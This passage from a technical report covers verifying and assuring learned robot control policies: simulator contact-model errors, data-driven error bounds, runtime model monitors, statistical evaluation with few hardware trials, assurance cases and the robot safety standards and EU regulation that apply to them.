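| Bullet, PhysX, ODE, DART | a pyramid replaces the cone of possible friction forces | friction depends on direction |
| MuJoCo, Drake | sliding surfaces repel each other before they touch | objects slide slightly above the surface |
| RaiSim | friction isn't exactly opposite to the motion | objects can slide too fast |

The four-sided pyramid that Le Lidec and colleagues describe can make friction along a diagonal 41% too strong, a factor of √2. At μ = 0.5, the 0.4 kg cup needs 3.9 newtons from each finger, but if its weight pulls along a diagonal, 2.8 newtons are enough in the simulator. A policy that learns in simulation to squeeze with 3 newtons per finger would therefore drop the real cup.

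The gap under sliding objects in MuJoCo and Drake is usually small. It equals the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient μ and the sliding speed. With a step of 2 ms, μ = 0.5 and a speed of 0.2 m/s, the gap is 0.2 mm.

MuJoCo and Drake also treat contacts as slightly soft, which makes the equations easier to solve. Le Lidec and colleagues write that MuJoCo's softness has no physical justification, while Drake's is more physically based. A fingertip that presses with 4 newtons on a contact with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre sinks 2 mm into the cup. As Abuelsamen points out, this depth depends on a number somebody chose, and none of the surveyed papers reports it for a fingertip holding an object. Softness can also affect friction, making objects that should stick oscillate sideways.

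A simulator that lets the hand and the object overlap can make a bad grasp look good. *GRIP* (2025) tested the same candidate grasps in Isaac Gym, which uses PhysX, and in a simulator with a stricter contact method. The hand and the object overlapped in many of the grasps that Isaac Gym accepted. A policy trained to reproduce those grasps would learn something that solid fingers can't do.

How much the contact model affects a result depends on the task. Le Lidec and colleagues ran the same walking controller for a four-legged robot with different contact models. The choice of model hardly mattered on flat ground with good grip, but the robot's speed differed considerably between models on bumpy, slippery ground. By analogy, a firm grasp should be less affected than pushing a box or turning an object between the fingers, but the study didn't test manipulation policies.

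Contact modelling may get more blame for failures on real robot hands than the evidence supports. Abuelsamen found only one result that links a measured model error to success on hardware. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 grasps with the most accurate model and in none with the least accurate. When researchers have identified a cause of failure, it has usually been perception or the motors. In the DeXtreme project, the hand and object overlapped when replayed in simulation because the cameras had misjudged the object's position, although later readers often blamed the contact model. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) could help separate these causes because it pairs simulated tasks with 3D-printable mechanisms whose contact behaviour researchers can adjust.

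Testing a policy in a second simulator is useful only if that simulator makes different errors. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) notes that MJX and MJWarp both build on MuJoCo, while Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both build on PhysX. A policy that passes in two simulators with the same base may have exploited the same approximation twice. A simulator's name may not identify its physics engine, since Isaac Lab can now run on either PhysX or a version of MuJoCo. Abuelsamen therefore asks researchers to report the physics engine and solver as well.

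## Carrying measured errors into the guarantee

A robot whose motion differs from its model can still have a valid guarantee if engineers bound the difference, add it to the model as an error term and repeat the proof. The bound has to come from measurements, and the larger it is, the less space the robot can use.

### The wall robot with 1 cm of error

In the wall example, the policy v = 0.5d gives d' = 0.95d, and the robot never touches the wall. Now suppose that each step can bring it up to 1 cm closer than planned:

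d' = 0.95d − w, with w between 0 and 0.01.

If w is always 0.01, the distance converges to d = −0.2, the solution of d = 0.95d − 0.01. That is 20 cm behind the wall, so the real robot crashes on the way there, within 35 steps (3.5 seconds) if it starts 1 m away. The set d > 0 is no longer an invariant, because a step from d = 0.01 can end at −0.0005.

Suppose the policy instead sets v = 0.5(d − 0.5), and the robot reverses when it is closer than 0.5 m. The update becomes

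d' = d − 0.05(d − 0.5) − w = 0.95d + 0.025 − w.

From any d of at least 0.3, the next distance is at least 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.3, so the set d ≥ 0.3 is invariant. At 0.3 m the robot reverses by 1 cm per step, which exactly offsets the worst error. If the error builds up evenly during a step, the distance also stays at or above 0.3 m between decisions. If the error all came at the start, the distance could dip to 0.29 m. A robot that can't reverse can't offset the error this way. If it slides 1 cm per step down a slope towards the wall, it will reach the wall whatever distance it aims for.

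To guarantee 0.3 m of clearance from the walls, the robot has to aim for 0.5 m. In a 4 × 4 m room, if we treat the robot as a point, this shrinks the area it can aim for from 11.6 to 9 m², a loss of 22%. In a corridor less than 1 m wide, no point is at least 0.5 m from both walls. The 0.2 m buffer is 20 times the error per step because the robot corrects only 5% of its deviation at each step. Doubling the correction to 10% would halve the buffer, provided the faster movements didn't add errors.

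An error bound that varies with the situation wastes less space. Suppose the error is at most 1 mm plus a tenth of the commanded movement. Because the robot moves slowly near its target distance, a buffer of 2.2 cm is enough and the robot can aim for 0.33 m. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes such a bound on the difference between a mathematical model and a simulator. The bound holds over the whole state space with a stated probability. However, it applies to the simulator's average next state, so random variation around that average needs a separate allowance.

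### Fitting the error sets to recordings

Conformant modelling takes the size of the error from data:

1. Write down a nominal model, such as d' = 0.95d + 0.025.
2. Record real runs.
3. Enlarge the model's error sets until the model can reproduce every recording.
4. Verify the enlarged model.

If the nominal model predicts that the robot will move from 0.800 m to 0.785 m in one step, but it reaches 0.779 m, the error is 6 mm. If the largest error in all recordings is 8 mm, the team can set w ≤ 0.008, which shrinks the buffer from 20 to 16 cm.

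Most robots have several kinds of error at once, such as in the starting position, the motors and the sensors. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives each kind a scaling factor. A linear program then finds the factors that keep the reachable sets small while still covering every recording.

The meaning of "cover" depends on the requirement. Reachset conformance requires each sensor reading to lie in the model's reachable set for that moment, which is enough to transfer a proof of "never closer than 0.3 m" to the robot. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce a run's whole sequence of readings, so it also transfers proofs of Linear Temporal Logic requirements on those readings, such as "after a request, go to the dock". Simulation conformance also applies to the robot's internal states.

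Suppose a disturbance pushes a resting pendulum left or right by the same amount, and the pendulum stays there for two readings, so both readings are always on the same side. The reachable set for each reading contains both left and right, so the two sets taken separately also allow "left, then right", which never happens. In Lützow and colleagues' tests on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, the reachset-conformant models reproduced none of the unseen runs as complete sequences, although their sets were nearly as large as those of the trace-conformant models. Simulation conformance made the quadrotor's sets 1.67 times as large in each output dimension.

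*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) fits the model separately for each contact state, which avoids computing reachable sets across every change between states.

A model that covers every error in 100 recorded runs may still miss a larger error in a future run. If all runs are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that run 101 has a larger error than every earlier run is at most 1 in 101. With several scaling factors, the chance is at most the number of factors divided by 101. For a pendulum model with five factors, Lützow and colleagues calculate that 500 recordings are enough to show, with more than 99.9999% confidence, that the model covers at least 95% of new recordings. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 recordings.

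Those recordings last only half a second each. A 60-second docking run contains 120 such windows, and if each had an independent 5% chance of falling outside the model, almost every run would have at least one window outside it. A team that wants a guarantee for whole runs should therefore record whole runs and fit the model to them.

The method also worked on recordings from a KUKA industrial arm. Models fitted to 200 half-second windows covered about 98% of unseen windows, slightly more than the theory guarantees. But the fitted and unseen windows came from the same 34 trajectories, so the result is weak evidence that the models would cover new motions. The team had also smoothed the signals, so the guarantee does not cover any brief peaks that the smoothing removed.

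### Conformal prediction with nine runs

Conformal prediction is a simpler way to turn recorded errors into a bound, and it makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Suppose the wall robot completes nine runs, and the team notes the largest one-step error in each. In millimetres, from smallest to largest, these invented errors are

3.2, 4.1, 4.4, 5.0, 5.7, 6.3, 7.1, 8.0, 11.0.

To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, the team takes the k-th smallest of the n errors, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With nine runs, k is 8 for 80% and the bound is 8 mm. For 90%, k is 9 and the bound is 11 mm. For 95%, k is 10, which exceeds the number of errors, so there is no bound and the team needs at least 19 runs.

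The formula works because the next run's largest error, ranked with the nine earlier ones, is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so the probability that it exceeds all nine is at most 10%. With w ≤ 0.011, the wall proof requires a buffer of 22 cm, so the robot has to aim for a distance of 0.52 m from the wall. Together, the proof and the calibration give a probability of at least 90% that the next run stays at least 0.3 m from the wall.

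That 90% is an average over all the sets of nine runs the team might have recorded. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of the true percentage for one fixed set. With these nine runs, the team can be 95% confident only that the bound holds in at least 72% of future runs. If the team recorded 99 runs and used the 90th smallest error as the bound, the true percentage would usually be between about 83% and 95%.

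This variation explains a result from Lützow and colleagues, who compared their method with a variant that reserves some recordings for conformal calibration. On the quadrotor, the original method always covered at least 90% of unseen runs, while the variant fell below 90% in up to 12 of 50 repetitions. The variant used as few as 12 of the 200 recordings for calibration.

The bound also doesn't limit how far the remaining runs can exceed it. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set can contain most future samples without being close to the full reachable set. One run in ten might exceed 11 mm by a millimetre or by half a metre.

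The same calculation works for other scores. Wan and colleagues describe monitors that predict a run's STL robustness and subtract a calibrated margin. If the predicted robustness is 0.05 m and 90% of predictions are at most 0.08 m too high, the lower limit is −0.03 m, and the robot should slow down. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a robot's spill detector on action sequences that caused spills, to limit the probability that the detector accepts another such sequence. Limiting that probability to 5% takes at least 19 recorded spills.

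### How a new building or policy breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this assumption.

A new building may produce larger errors than the calibration runs did. If its floor is so smooth that every run has an error of 15 mm, the 11 mm bound fails every time, and the calibration data would not show it. An updated policy can have the same effect, for example if it drives faster and the wheels slip more. Even changing the wall robot's target from 0.5 to 0.52 m is an update, so strictly speaking the team would have to record nine new runs, which might then require another change of target. The team can avoid this loop by starting with a generous target and checking it once.

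Other changes are easier to overlook. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a different control rate or observation history changes the system under evaluation.

If a team recalibrates for every building and policy version, the risk of a wrong approval adds up over many updates. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) addresses this with a method called Dejavu, which gives each safety test its own error probability and limits their sum, however many updates follow. For example, the tests could use 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, which never add up to more than 5%. Later approvals then need more evidence. By the zero-failure formula, showing that a policy fails in less than 1% of runs would take about 370 clean trials for the first version and 990 for the tenth. The paper tested Dejavu on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators. According to the paper,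 a poor simulator increases the amount of real data the method needs but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### A learned model of lidar reflections

An error bound of a few millimetres can't describe the reflections that made the F1/10 racing car crash, since a missing echo changes a reading by metres. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, used 115 recorded runs of that car to learn where reflections occur:

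1. They estimated the car's position and heading at each moment from the lidar scans.
2. They computed the ideal scan for that position, with 21 rays.
3. They labelled a ray as corrupted if its real and ideal readings differed by more than a threshold.
4. They trained a network to predict the corrupted rays from the position and the ideal scan.

In simulation, the noise model sets every ray that the network flags to the lidar's maximum range. The network is a yes-or-no classifier because a network that outputs distances directly is continuous, so it would also produce readings between "wall" and "no echo", which the real lidar doesn't return.

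They then ran the original controllers in simulation with this noise. The table gives the percentage of runs without a crash for the four controllers they highlight. The medium noise model has five layers of 100 neurons, and the largest has six layers of 200.

| Controller | Real car | Medium noise model | Largest noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 3 | 80% | 88% | 97% |
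| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 90% | 92% | 74% |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 90% | 98% | 91% |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 3 | 0% | 29% | 27% |

Waite and colleagues call the simulated and real crash numbers very close. The medium model separates the one bad controller from the three good ones, but the appendix covers all 12 controllers, and one of them was safe in 40% of real runs and 88% of simulated ones. Each real figure comes from about ten runs, but this gap is too large to blame on chance. A simulator that overestimates safety in this way would make a dangerous controller look acceptable.

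The comparison also lacks independent data, because the noise models were trained on all 115 runs. The largest model may have overfitted, since it got every ray right in every training scan but was less accurate than the medium model for two of the four controllers.

The team trained a second network, a denoiser, to convert a noisy scan back into an ideal one, then used Verisig to verify the complete loop of car, medium noise model, denoiser and the first TD3 controller in the table. The proof shows that, from the same starting range and within the same 7 seconds as in the original proof, the car takes the turn without crashing and gets well into the next hallway. Verisig had to verify 8,236 pieces at an average of three hours each, or 2.8 years of computing if they run one after another.

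This theorem accounts for a fault that the original proof left out, but only as the noise model predicts it. The medium model got at least one ray wrong in 13% of the training scans, or about nine scans in a 7-second run, and the proof doesn't cover those errors. The controller had also been safe in nine of ten real runs without a denoiser. It would have been more informative to add the denoiser to a controller that always crashed and test it on the physical car, which the team leaves to future work.

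### Checking the model while the robot moves

An action shield checks what the policy is about to do. A model monitor checks whether the robot then moved as the model allows. For the wall robot, the condition is

0.95d + 0.015 ≤ d' ≤ 0.95d + 0.025.

From 0.6 m, the next reading must be between 0.585 and 0.595 m. If it is 0.57 m, the error was larger than the proof allows.

ModelPlex (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) automatically derives such conditions from a model in differential dynamic logic and proves them correct. If they hold throughout a run, the safety proof applies to that run. Simplex, an older type of monitor, supervises only the controller's decisions, while ModelPlex also checks the physical motion (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). Because the monitor is itself a program that can contain rounding errors, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic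 Logic* extends the chain of proofs to the code that runs on the robot, including its interval arithmetic.

At the glass wall, the lidar gets no echo and keeps reporting its maximum of 5 m. The policy drives at 2.25 m/s, so the next reading should be about 4.77 m. Because it is still 5 m, the monitor raises an alarm after one step. But readings also normally stay at 5 m in a large room, and if the team exempts maximum readings for that reason, the monitor never raises the alarm. If the lidar instead detects a brick wall 3 m behind the glass, every reading shrinks exactly as predicted, and the robot passes all checks until it hits the glass.

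Sensor errors also make a monitor less sensitive. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't fully reveal the true state. If each wall reading can be off by 5 mm in either direction, the monitor has to accept readings up to 2 cm below the prediction. With unlucky sensor errors, a 3 cm slip could then pass unnoticed in a single step.

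### When the model no longer fits

A monitor detects a violation only after the robot has moved. If the wall robot slips 5 cm at a distance of 0.32 m, it is already at about 0.28 m when the alarm comes. The proof should therefore reserve some distance for the response, which shouldn't depend on the assumption that has just failed. For example, the robot can't rely on braking, the obvious response, if the alarm came from a floor too slippery to brake on.

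One option is to verify several models in advance. If the robot measures an error of 1.4 cm, it could switch to a model that allows 1.5 cm and aim for 0.6 m. If it is still at least 0.3 m from the wall when it switches, the new model's proof applies from then on. *Safe AI for CPS* describes a related approach, model-update learning, which uses multiple models to handle uncertainty. For instance, a robot that doesn't know whether a floor is wet could restrict itself to actions that are safe on both wet and dry floors until its measurements rule one out.

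*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) applies monitoring to a robot that is still learning. While observations fit the model, the learning agent may choose only actions that the proof allows, and the paper proves that this keeps it safe. When the monitor detects a mismatch, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model describes, which may require actions the proof would have forbidden. For example, if a slope moves the wall robot 3 cm closer per step, reversing at 1 cm per step won't stop it from approaching the wall, even though the old proof allows that action.

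The safety proof doesn't cover this search. Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simple model of adaptive cruise control, where a wrong attempt does no damage. A robot near people would do better to stop and call an operator if it can, and to learn only if standing still is more dangerous.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Teams that only need to estimate how well a policy performs on hardware still have to run many trials. According to *Physical AI*, telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy. More simulation alone can't replace these trials. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that repeated runs reduce sampling error but not the simulator's systematic errors.

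SureSim, the method that shifts a simulated estimate by the average difference between paired trials, comes from *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). It also computes a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials. The team tested it on a Franka arm that picked up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate or in a box, with partial credit for a successful grasp. Each test used 60 pairs. The diffusion policy had up to 700 additional simulations, and the π0 policy had more than 2,100 in its first setting:

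| Policy | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

For the diffusion policy, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the 60 real scores for this policy is an average of five runs, so they took 300 runs in total.

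The savings come from the correlation between real and simulated scores. If the two have equal variance, the variance of their difference is 2 × (1 − correlation) times that of the real scores, so the correction helps only if the correlation is above 0.5. Extra simulations soon stop helping because the 60 differences limit the precision. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulations for π0, but the interval stopped shrinking by about 5,000.

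Control variates, which Sim2Val uses for automated driving, instead weight the simulated scores by how well they predict the real ones. In a simulated test, Badithela and colleagues found that confidence intervals built this way could miss the true value more often than their stated error rate as the number of simulations grew. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with confidence intervals that stay valid even if the team checks them after every real run and stops early, but its examples are synthetic.

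Better scoring can reduce the number of hardware trials more than simulation does. Abuelsamen cites a method that scores partial progress and stops as soon as the result is clear, which cut hardware trials by about 45%. In one case, establishing a difference between policies took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with continuous scores.

These savings don't extend to rare collisions. Suppose a robot completes 60 real runs without a collision, and its simulator shows none in a million runs. If the robot would hit a glass door that the simulator lacks in 4% of real runs, the team would still have had a 9% chance of seeing these results. A 95% upper limit on the collision rate that assumes nothing about the simulator therefore can't be lower than 4.9%, the limit from the 60 real runs alone.

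A lower limit needs an assumption about how much the simulator and reality can differ. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) shows how to adjust a limit from simulation for a stated amount of mismatch. In the simplest case, 3,000 simulated runs without a failure give a limit of 0.1% on the simulated failure rate. If the mismatch can change the outcome of at most 2% of runs, the limit for the real robot is 2.1%. Almost all of that comes from the assumed 2%, which the team has to justify with real data.

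## Building the assurance case and meeting the standards

A failure limit such as 2.1% is useful only once someone has decided which failures matter and how many are acceptable. An assurance case records those decisions and links them to the evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, so a case for a robot in a factory corridor doesn't cover the same robot in a hospital.

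### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers derive safety requirements by working backwards from harm. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. Here is an invented example for a wheeled robot with an arm that delivers boxes along a corridor:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | a person is injured |
| Hazard | the robot is moving and a person is too close for it to stop in time |
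| Unsafe control action | the policy keeps driving at full speed past a doorway |
| Loss scenario | the door frame hides a person from the lidar until they are 0.8 m away |
| Requirement | drive at 0.2 m/s or less within 2 m of a doorway |

The speed limit follows from the robot's braking. Suppose the robot reacts within 0.2 s and brakes at 1 m/s². It then takes 0.4 s and 6 cm to stop from 0.2 m/s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm in that time, so someone who appears 80 cm away can't reach the robot while it is still moving.

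The requirement can be written as G (doorway distance < 2 ⇒ speed ≤ 0.2). A proof can establish that, in the model, the safety software never permits a higher speed near a doorway. Braking tests measure whether the physical robot stops within 6 cm, and a monitor can raise an alarm if it slides further on a wet floor. If the assurance case lists these as separate claims, a reviewer can see that the proof doesn't cover the brakes.

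### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

AMLAS addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to RL and called the result AMLAS-RL. Their running example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. Its policy receives 48 distance readings and sets two wheel speeds, and its energy lasts for 250 time steps. The method has six stages, each of which adds evidence to the argument:

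1. Safety scoping sets the requirements. A hazard study found that about 20 steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at risk, and that recovering a damaged vehicle endangers the operators. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions.
2. The next stage translates these into requirements on the learned component. Because the policy controls the whole vehicle, they stay the same. The engineers only mark the two that conflict with reaching the goal quickly.
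3. Data management normally specifies a data set. An RL policy generates its own data, so the developers write a training plan and a test plan instead. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers can't see.
4. Model learning produces the policy and a development log that includes the reward function. The developers then test the policy in 1,000 missions.
5. In model verification, the independent team runs 500 missions from random starts and 250 from starts 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. It also builds a Markov model from 5,000 missions for the model checker PRISM.
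6. Deployment tests the policy inside the complete system and logs sequences of bad behaviour. For example, the vehicle might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its load.

The policy got no further than the fifth stage:

| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches goal: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
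| Steps in unsafe zones: at most 20 | 15.9 (mean) | 15.5 (mean) | 23.5 (mean) | 17.5 (mean) |
| Collides: at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle complies in general but fails the first two requirements near the obstacle, so the team should return to stage 3. The independent team found this weakness because it chose difficult starts, which is a good reason to keep its plan separate.

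The general result is less certain than it looks in the table. Even over 5,000 missions, a 60.4% success rate gives a lower 95% confidence limit of only about 59.3%. If the true rate is 60.4%, showing that it exceeds 60% would take roughly 40,000 missions. A policy that meets the target could also score 57.6% near the obstacle by chance. The unsafe-zone limit applies to every mission, but the table gives averages, so individual missions could be far above 20 steps.

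The model checker, PRISM, adds little independent evidence here. If the team estimated the Markov model by counting transitions in complete missions, the model's probability of reaching the goal must equal the share of those missions that reached it. PRISM would be more useful for finding situations that are likely to lead to a collision.

The paper also contains two slips of the kind reviewers should look for in any assurance case. It defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as the goal, then swaps them in the formulas for the model checker. As printed, the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions and success in at most 10%. The printed reward formula also subtracts a negative cost, so a crash would earn the vehicle 10 points. The results suggest that the team ran the intended versions.

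### Testing a mission in parts

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) describes seven steps, from requirements through training to qualification and integration. Engineers repeat the middle steps for several algorithms and compare the trained agents. A separate paper, *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), covers the hazard analysis used in the process.

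Ordinary STPA examines the commands that pass between a system's components. An end-to-end policy has no such components, so RL-STPA divides the mission into subtasks. For a simulated delivery drone in a forest, these are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Analysts list how the policy could act unsafely in each. In obstacle avoidance, it could fail to evade a tree, evade one that isn't there, or evade too late or too weakly. They then disturb each subtask with wind, sensor noise or delays and record when the policy fails.

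The drone avoided a single tree in every run without wind and in 95% of runs at a wind speed of 4.5 m/s. Its success rate fell to 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if conditions otherwise resemble its training. This conclusion is too generous. If each wind level had 20 runs, as the baseline did, a 95% success rate means one failure, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. According to the paper, the drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m without any wind, although the 2025 slides state that it kept the minimum distance.

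The next step is to train on the disturbances that caused failures. Senczyszyn and colleagues report that adding wind to the training raised success from 55% to 95%. If both figures come from 20 runs, the improvement is probably real, but the new policy would need more tests before anyone relied on it.

AMLAS-RL gives clearer rules about who checks the policy and what they must record, while RL-STPA gives a better procedure for choosing difficult test cases. A team could use RL-STPA to write the verification plan in AMLAS-RL's third stage. Neither example includes a proof about the policy itself, and Senczyszyn and colleagues list formal verification as future work.

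### Where formal verification belongs

Imrie and colleagues use formal methods in the fifth stage. It makes sense to start earlier and continue after deployment:

1. Before training, engineers review the specification by applying each formula to example runs. This would have exposed the swapped states, because a set of perfect missions would have failed the check. A solver can also check that the rules never forbid every action at once.
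2. When choosing between candidate policies, they run a network verifier on each, which can reject bad policies before anyone spends days testing them.
3. Before hardware trials, they attempt a closed-loop proof. This identifies what the trials have to measure, such as the longest delay and the weakest braking with which the robot is still safe.
4. In deployment, verified monitors check those limits while the robot moves.
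5. After any change to the policy, the sensors or the site, the team repeats every check that the change affects.

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives similar advice about changes. Teams should recheck both the changed module and the modules it affects, and plan in advance for events that could make a change necessary. For a learned skill, this could look as follows:

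| Change | Checks to repeat | What can stay valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | network proof, success rate, number of shield interventions | proof about the motion, if it covers every action the shield permits |
| New or moved lidar | sensing errors, comparison of recorded inputs | network proof, if the input format and range are the same |
| New building | hazard analysis, motion and sensing errors, site tests | both proofs, if the new errors are within the old bounds |

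### An assurance case for a shared corridor

Suppose the delivery robot works in a 2 m wide factory corridor that staff and visitors share. It drives at up to 0.5 m/s with its arm folded, and it loads and unloads behind closed doors at either end. The top claim is that the robot, with its current software, is acceptably safe for people in this corridor. Four subclaims support it:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumptions |
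|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it can hit a person it has detected | closed-loop proof of the braking rule, braking tests | braking of at least 1 m/s², reaction within 0.2 s, people no faster than 1.6 m/s |
| The safety scanner detects people in time | the scanner's certificate, trials with wheelchairs, crutches and trolleys | clean lens, part of every person at scanner height |
| The arm stays folded and holds the box while the base moves | geometric proof, a lock on the base, drop tests | correct joint sensors, boxes of up to 2 kg |
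| The robot stops safely if it leaves the conditions assumed above | verified monitor, trials with wet floors and delayed commands | the sensors can measure the change, and enough space remains to stop |

From 0.5 m/s, the robot needs 0.7 s to stop and travels 22.5 cm. A person can cover 1.12 m in that time. With another 5 cm for measurement error, the robot has to start braking when someone is 1.40 m away. If it is 0.6 m wide and drives along the middle of the corridor, a person passing it has only 0.7 m of space, so the robot has to slow down for everyone who passes. At 0.15 m/s it needs a gap of 0.65 m, so it can keep moving.

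Each assumption needs its own evidence. If a robot detects a child 1.40 m away running towards it at 3 m/s, the child reaches it about 0.4 s later, while the robot is still moving at 0.3 m/s. Allowing for a running child would increase the gap to about 2.4 m. The alternative is to show that nobody runs in this corridor, which is hard to guarantee if visitors bring children.

Tests alone can't support the second subclaim. Even 3,000 encounters without a missed person are compatible with a miss rate of 0.1%, or one miss every five days at 200 encounters a day. The team therefore relies on a certified scanner and uses its own trials to find problems specific to the corridor.

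The learned navigation policy appears in none of the four subclaims because the braking rule applies whatever the policy proposes. A proof about the network can instead support a claim about usefulness, for example that the policy doesn't repeatedly trigger the brakes by driving toward people.

No proof covers the claim that these four subclaims are enough. The robot could stop exactly as proved and still block a wheelchair user's way out during a fire, or a visitor with poor eyesight could trip over it. Support for the claim comes instead from the hazard analysis, near-miss reports and reviewers who know the corridor. Someone also has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

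### Standards and law in late 2026

The standard that applies to this robot depends partly on who may use the corridor. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), part 1 of ISO 10218:2025, covers industrial robots, but not in places open to the public. The revised ISO 10218 incorporates the earlier rules for robots that work alongside people, as The Robot Report explains. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, it also states more clearly the requirements for functional safety, which concerns the controls that reduce risk, such as an emergency stop.

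ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, is the closer fit when visitors are present. Its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026.

Closing the corridor to visitors would create a different problem, because ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO acknowledged this gap when it proposed a new standard for self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. A separate ISO standard for industrial mobile robots that don't need active balance is still a working draft.

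ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of a machine's controls, and testing companies such as TÜV Rheinland use it to assess robots. The main document for AI is TR 5469, which the testing company Nemko describes as guidance without mandatory requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Part 1 includes both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Voting on the committee draft of part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026.

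In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed how the AI Act treats machinery. Manufacturers will no longer have to meet the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems separately. Instead, the European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. European Parliament documents give the same date for AI used as a safety component in other regulated products, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Only certain provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to machinery, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

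For about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without these detailed AI requirements, but its general health and safety requirements will still cover learned components. EUROGIP says manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance until the machinery standards cover AI.

None of these documents appears to require a formal proof of a learned component:

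| Document | Position on formal proof of learned components |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025, ISO 13482, ISO 25785-1 | not mentioned in their published scopes |
| ISO 13849 | concerned with the reliability of safety controls, not with proofs about policies |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | permitted, but "hardly possible" for a whole AI system |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | may set requirements for methods, but still a draft |
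| EU Machinery Regulation | permitted as evidence, because the law sets safety goals and leaves methods open |
| EU AI Act requirements for machinery | depends on the text the Commission adopts by August 2028 |

TR 5469 attributes its doubts to the size of the executable code, which limits formal analysis to portions of it. The verification results for small safety modules and large camera policies are consistent with this explanation. A manufacturer can present a proof as evidence but will still need the tests, the hazard analysis and the documentation.

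### Keeping safety functions separate from the learned policy

Manufacturers can avoid having to certify the learned policy by assigning the safety functions to separate, simpler components. The policy determines where the robot drives, while a safety scanner and a small controller can slow or stop the motors regardless of the policy's output.

The reliability targets make it attractive to assign the safety function to a simple stop circuit instead of the learned policy. ISO 13849 grades safety functions by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour, and its performance level d requires a probability below one in a million. Showing this for a learned policy by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years on one robot. For a stop circuit, engineers can calculate the probability from the failure rates of its parts, its redundancy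 and its self-checks. They can also retrain the policy without recertifying the circuit, as long as the circuit's assumptions still hold.

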